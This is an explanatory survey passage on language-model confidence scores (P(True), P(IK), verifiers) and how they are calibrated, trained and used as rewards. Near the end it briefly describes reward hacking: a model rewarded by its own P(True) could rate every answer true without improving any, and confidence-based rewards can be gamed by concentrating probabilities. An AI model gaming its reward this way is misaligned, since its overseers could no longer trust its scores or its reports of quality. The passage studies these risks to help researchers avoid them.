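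With its first choice hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after opposing advice by an average of 2.6 times the correct amount. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37. After supporting advice, it raised its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this isn't simple sycophancy, which should exaggerate the response to supporting advice too. Tran's users didn't indicate how reliable they were, so there is no correct amount to compare the falls in P(True) with.

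### P(True) in other conversations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, found less stable calibration. They replied to each answer with one of eight messages chosen at random, such as "Are you certain about that?" or a claim that most people would disagree. Only one of the eight proposed another answer. The table shows the ECE of P(True) before and after the first such reply.

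| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.41 → 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.44 |

P(True)'s calibration worsened in eight of the nine cases, and its ECE rose by 0.06 on average across all nine. The ECE of likelihood and of stated confidence rose by 0.11 on average, so P(True)'s calibration again worsened less than that of the other two.

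The result for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA conflicts with Tran's, in which ECE fell slightly on the same model and benchmark. The type of pushback may explain the difference. A vague objection can lead the model to make a mistake of its own, which is harder for it to recognize than a specific wrong answer suggested by the user. The two studies also used different questions and graded the answers differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether P(True) also became worse at ranking answers.

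Conversations can also give the model helpful clues. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models on guessing games and quiz questions in which each turn added a hint. P(True) generally rose as the hints accumulated, but it was far too high. In a city-guessing game, Llama 3.1 70B was right 19% of the time, and the average gap between its P(True) and its accuracy at each stage was 0.80.

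To test whether P(True) depended on the evidence or just on the length of the conversation, researchers replaced some hints with an empty exchange in which the assistant asked whether this was a valid hint and the user said yes. In the city game, P(True) rose by an average of 14 points after a real hint and 6 points after an empty exchange. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 10 points after a real hint and 12 after an empty exchange. In a version of twenty questions, however, the empty exchanges lowered P(True) by an average of 4 points.

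P(True) changed with the layout of the conversation even when the information was the same. Condensing the city clues into a single summary lowered the average P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.81 to 0.52, although summaries made little difference to accuracy across the experiments.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues got better calibration in the city game by asking whether the clues were enough to show that the guess was the only correct answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the average gap from 0.80 to 0.05. An early guess may be only one of many cities that fit the clues so far, and the new question directs the model to that possibility. On the quiz questions, which had a single right answer from the start, the new question reduced the same model's gap by less, from 0.37 to 0.12 on one set and from 0.36 to 0.23 on the other.

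## Training a model to judge its own answers

Prompted P(True) relies on a judgment the model can already make. A developer with graded answers can instead train the model so that the probability of "true" matches how often such answers are right. The same grades can train a separate output, such as a score based on the question alone.

### Fitting the verdict to graded answers

The model first answers a set of questions, often several times each. A program or another language model then grades every answer against a reference. Finally, the developer puts each question and answer into a verification prompt and trains the model to give the correct verdict. The usual supervised loss is cross-entropy, which is lowest when P(True) equals the share of right answers.

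The slope of the loss, as the gap between the logits of "true" and "false" grows, shows why. With $p$ for P(True), the slope is $p - 1$ for a right answer and $p$ for a wrong one. If a share $b$ of the answers is right and the model can't tell them apart, the average slope is

$$b(p-1) + (1-b)p = p - b$$

Training therefore moves $p$ toward $b$ until the two are equal. If 70% of the answers are right, the average loss is 0.61 at a P(True) of 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. A loss whose average is lowest at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the same principle to confidence levels that a model writes out.

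The result holds only for the frequencies in the training data. Many developers train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which changes those frequencies. If a model is normally right 80% of the time, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gets a P(True) of 0.5 after balanced training. Adding $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ to every logit gap corrects this without changing the ranking of the answers.

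### Training the "true" token

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained their "indirect logit" on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, using about 10,000 of its answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labeled true or false. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many right answers. The table gives Brier scores. The constant is the fixed probability that scored best on the training problems.

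| Score | Multiplication and division | Many right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained "True" token | 0.117 | 0.337 |
| Trained written percentage | 0.155 | 0.220 |
| Answer likelihood, untrained | 0.104 | 0.374 |
| Constant | 0.153 | 0.341 |

The trained token did well on multiplication and division, but on questions with many right answers it did worse than always predicting 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the questions with many right answers, so a model that had learned to assign low probabilities in training was badly underconfident on the latter. Training on multiplication and division instead, where GPT-3 made even more mistakes, worsened the Brier score on the questions with many right answers to 0.439.

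Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that more varied training data helped in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They collected about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets and trained six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. One method left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal activations. Two others trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), a small set of added weights that change how the model processes text. One of them kept the separate classifier, and the other gave the model a verification prompt and used the probability of the tokens that answer it.

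On MMLU questions without listed options, the adapter with the verification prompt worked much better than the classifier on the unchanged model. Even the weakest trained model ranked its answers far better than the best untrained model did with a prompt. Training on about 1,000 graded answers gave most of the benefit, and the gains from adding more shrank after about 5,000. Penalizing large departures from the original model's predictions lowered the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

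The training data contained no programming tasks, so Kapoor and colleagues used 62 easy programming problems to test whether the training transferred. AUROC rose by 19 to 23 percentage points in all three models, but ECE improved in only one, Mistral 7B, and got slightly worse in the other two. Llama 2 7B solved only about two of the problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain.

These models are now old, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used nearly the same recipe on Qwen3-14B in October 2026. The model gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the 8,000 graded answers, using cross-entropy on the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. The original model still wrote the answers at test time, so all the scores in the table are for the same answers. "Rescaled" means the researchers multiplied the logit gap by one constant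 and added another, both fitted on another 500 TriviaQA questions.

| Score | AUROC, TriviaQA | Brier score, TriviaQA | AUROC, NQ-Open | Brier score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted P(True) | 0.779 | 0.314 | 0.648 | 0.544 |
| Prompted, rescaled | 0.779 | 0.189 | 0.648 | 0.237 |
| Trained P(True) | 0.852 | 0.161 | 0.787 | 0.179 |
| Trained, rescaled | 0.852 | 0.154 | 0.787 | 0.172 |

Rescaling alone provided most of the improvement in the Brier score on TriviaQA. The rise in AUROC required training, since rescaling didn't change the order of the answers. Fitting the two constants on the 8,000 training labels didn't help either, so the adapter must have learned something about the questions and answers that wasn't in the original score.

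Averaged over confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system answered 20% of TriviaQA questions with the rescaled prompted score and 31% with the trained score. The share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. The trained score also ranked answers better on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries that the adapter was not trained on, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.85, 34% of the answers given were wrong, when no more than 15% should have been. Averaged over the two thresholds, the system would have done better on NQ-Open by never answering.

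The grader also affects what the model learns. This study counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed reference answer, and a review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that this rule had marked wrong. The sample was not representative, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. But a model trained on these labels learns the probability that an answer will match a reference answer, which is lower than the probability that it is true.

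### P(IK): confidence before any answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that it will answer a question correctly, without seeing a proposed answer. They added a new output to the model, called a value head, and trained it together with the rest of the network. They had also tried asking the model to state a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

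For each training question, the model gave 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". By the calculation above, the best output for that question is 20/30, or 0.67.

The table shows AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, so these figures measure how well P(IK) ranks questions. P(IK) can't rank different answers to the same question.

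| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to Lambada, where P(IK) was low for nearly every question. Adding the other tasks corrected this and raised the AUROC on GSM8K, which was in neither training set. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, though the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

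P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, even though the model was trained to predict it from questions alone. P(IK) was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%. Misleading hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), though less than hints that led to the right answer.

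### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model could predict its own mistakes fairly well just by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test whether this was happening, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They compared the models' P(IK) scores on TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

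| Set of questions | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the set of questions it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have the higher average on the same set, so the score contains some information about the particular model. However, the differences are only 0.055 and 0.068, even on questions chosen because the models' knowledge differed.

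In a second test, each model was trained to predict the other's record. For B's record, the model trained from B had an AUROC of 0.872, and the model trained from A had 0.846. For A's record, both had an AUROC of 0.863.

In a similar test on judging proposed answers, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in their training data with wrong options but kept the original labels. The model could therefore learn only which questions usually led to mistakes. This model did about as well as the classifier on an unchanged model, but significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The trained score's success therefore depends partly on the difficulty of the question and partly on the content of the answer.

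After training, Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers by likely correctness more accurately than Llama 2 7B did, which suggests that a model doesn't need to have given an answer to judge it well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses a training prompt that names another model and asks whether it will answer a question correctly. A trained score can therefore be useful without being self-knowledge, and a developer can use one model to judge the answers of several others.

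### Verifiers scored by the probability of "Yes"

A verifier is a model trained to score proposed solutions, usually so that a system can generate several and keep the best one. Developers had mostly trained verifiers as classifiers with a separate numerical output. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. P(True) is calculated the same way, but a verifier can be a different model from the one that wrote the solution. In their math experiments, Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters judged solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

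The direct version, which gives its verdict immediately, did about as well as a classifier or slightly better. A second version writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks. Using this score to choose among Gemini's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers trained only on grade-school math also raised accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%.

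One GSM8K solution applied a discount to two streaming services as if they cost $10 together, although the problem said $10 each. The classifier scored this solution 0.999, while the average score after written checks was 0.0015. To create training examples of such checks, the researchers gave Gemini a reference solution alongside the one to be checked, and kept only the checks with the right verdict.

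Training the verifier to produce correct solutions as well as judge them improved its verdicts, but too much of this training made them worse. The main results measure which solution the verifier picks, so they are evidence of how well it ranks solutions, not of whether its scores are calibrated. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so its scores would need the correction described above before anyone could read them as probabilities.

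### Training written scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (June 2026) trains a model to score its own open-ended responses instead of estimating P(True). After each response, the model writes five scores from 0 to 9, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. It learns to match the scores that GPT-5.4 gives, and its scores are not checked against known answers.

The method alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised training. The reinforcement learning step rewards both good responses and accurate predictions of the judge's scores. The supervised step then replaces the model's scores with the judge's and applies the loss only to those score tokens, so it doesn't train the response itself. After 15 rounds with 160 different examples, Qwen3-4B's agreement with the judge rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on one benchmark and from about 0.51 to 0.61 on two others, on a scale where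 1 is perfect agreement.

A developer can also train a model's written confidence without graded answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses the model's own P(True) as the target. Because models tend to approve any answer they are given, the method first compares the P(True) of the chosen answer with that of alternative answers. The written confidence can then reflect the information in P(True), but also its mistakes.

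### Using P(True) as a reward

If P(True) can identify a model's better answers, a developer can use it to train the model to give such answers more often. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Each model wrote several responses to a prompt and scored them with P(True). The researchers then used DPO to train each model to prefer its high-scoring responses. For biographies, they had GPT-3.5 split each response into claims and averaged the claims' P(True) scores.

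Prompted P(True) was overconfident, so they first trained the model's verdicts on graded answers to about 82,000 prompts. Their loss has the form of a preference loss on the log-probabilities of the right and wrong verdicts, and it equals the cross-entropy above when P(True) is renormalized over the two verdicts. Using the trained score as the reward raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by about 13% and the share of accurate claims in biographies by about 4%. On biographies, the gain over using prompted P(True) as the reward was also about 4%, which suggests the prompted score was of little use as a reward there.

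A calculation shows how much the quality of the judgments matters. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a common misconception 40%, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| P(True) of right answer | P(True) of misconception | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
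|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 60% | 17% |

Only differences in how the model judges answers to the same question matter here, so approving every answer equally does no harm in this calculation. If the model prefers a common mistake, however, that mistake becomes more common. An AUROC measured across many questions is a poor measure of this risk. Song and colleagues found that a similar score was nearly useless for choosing among a model's answers to the same factual question.

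The risk is greater if training can change the judge. A model rewarded only by its own P(True) could get the maximum reward by judging every answer true, without improving any of them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues avoided this by scoring the responses before DPO began, so training could not change the scores it used.

In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer and to judge its answers at the same time, but used an outside check to train the judging. At the end of each solution, their method converts the log-probability of one otherwise unused token to a score near 1 for right solutions and near 0 for wrong ones. During reinforcement learning on math problems, an extra loss kept this score close to the result of a program that checked the final answer. Computing the score requires one extra token and no verification prompt.

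The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with this method. Verification is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its own right and wrong solutions, so random guessing would score about 50. The ordinary models gave their verdicts when prompted.

| Starting model | Verification, ordinary | Verification, LaSeR | Math accuracy, ordinary | Math accuracy, LaSeR | Math accuracy, score not used as reward |
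|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 30.8% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 41.8% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 45.0% | 45.5% | 45.4% |

Training greatly improved the models' verdicts, but adding the score to the reward raised math accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. The program's verdict still made up 90% of the training signal. On general reasoning questions, where a less reliable model checked the answers, verification reached only 65 to 70, and adding the score made performance worse. Yang and colleagues attributed this to noise in the score and left the score out of the reward for those questions.

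Other methods reward confidence without asking the model to judge its answer. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes Intuitor, which rewards a model when its next-token probabilities are far from uniform. A model can increase that reward by concentrating its probabilities, even if its answers don't improve. Majority voting, which rewards answers that match the model's most common one, can also reinforce a common mistake. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats this danger as dependent on whether a reward's errors point in the same direction across a batch of training examples. By that reasoning, random errors in P(True) could partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for fluent false answers would not.

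*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) still uses an outside check of whether each answer is correct. It rewards the model both for a correct answer and for an accurate written confidence, with accuracy measured by the Brier score. If the two parts have equal weight, a calibrated model with probability $p$ of being right expects a reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows is wrong just to predict the failure accurately. The Brier term also doesn't push confidence towards 0 or 1, unlike a reward of 1 for each correct true-or-false verdict.
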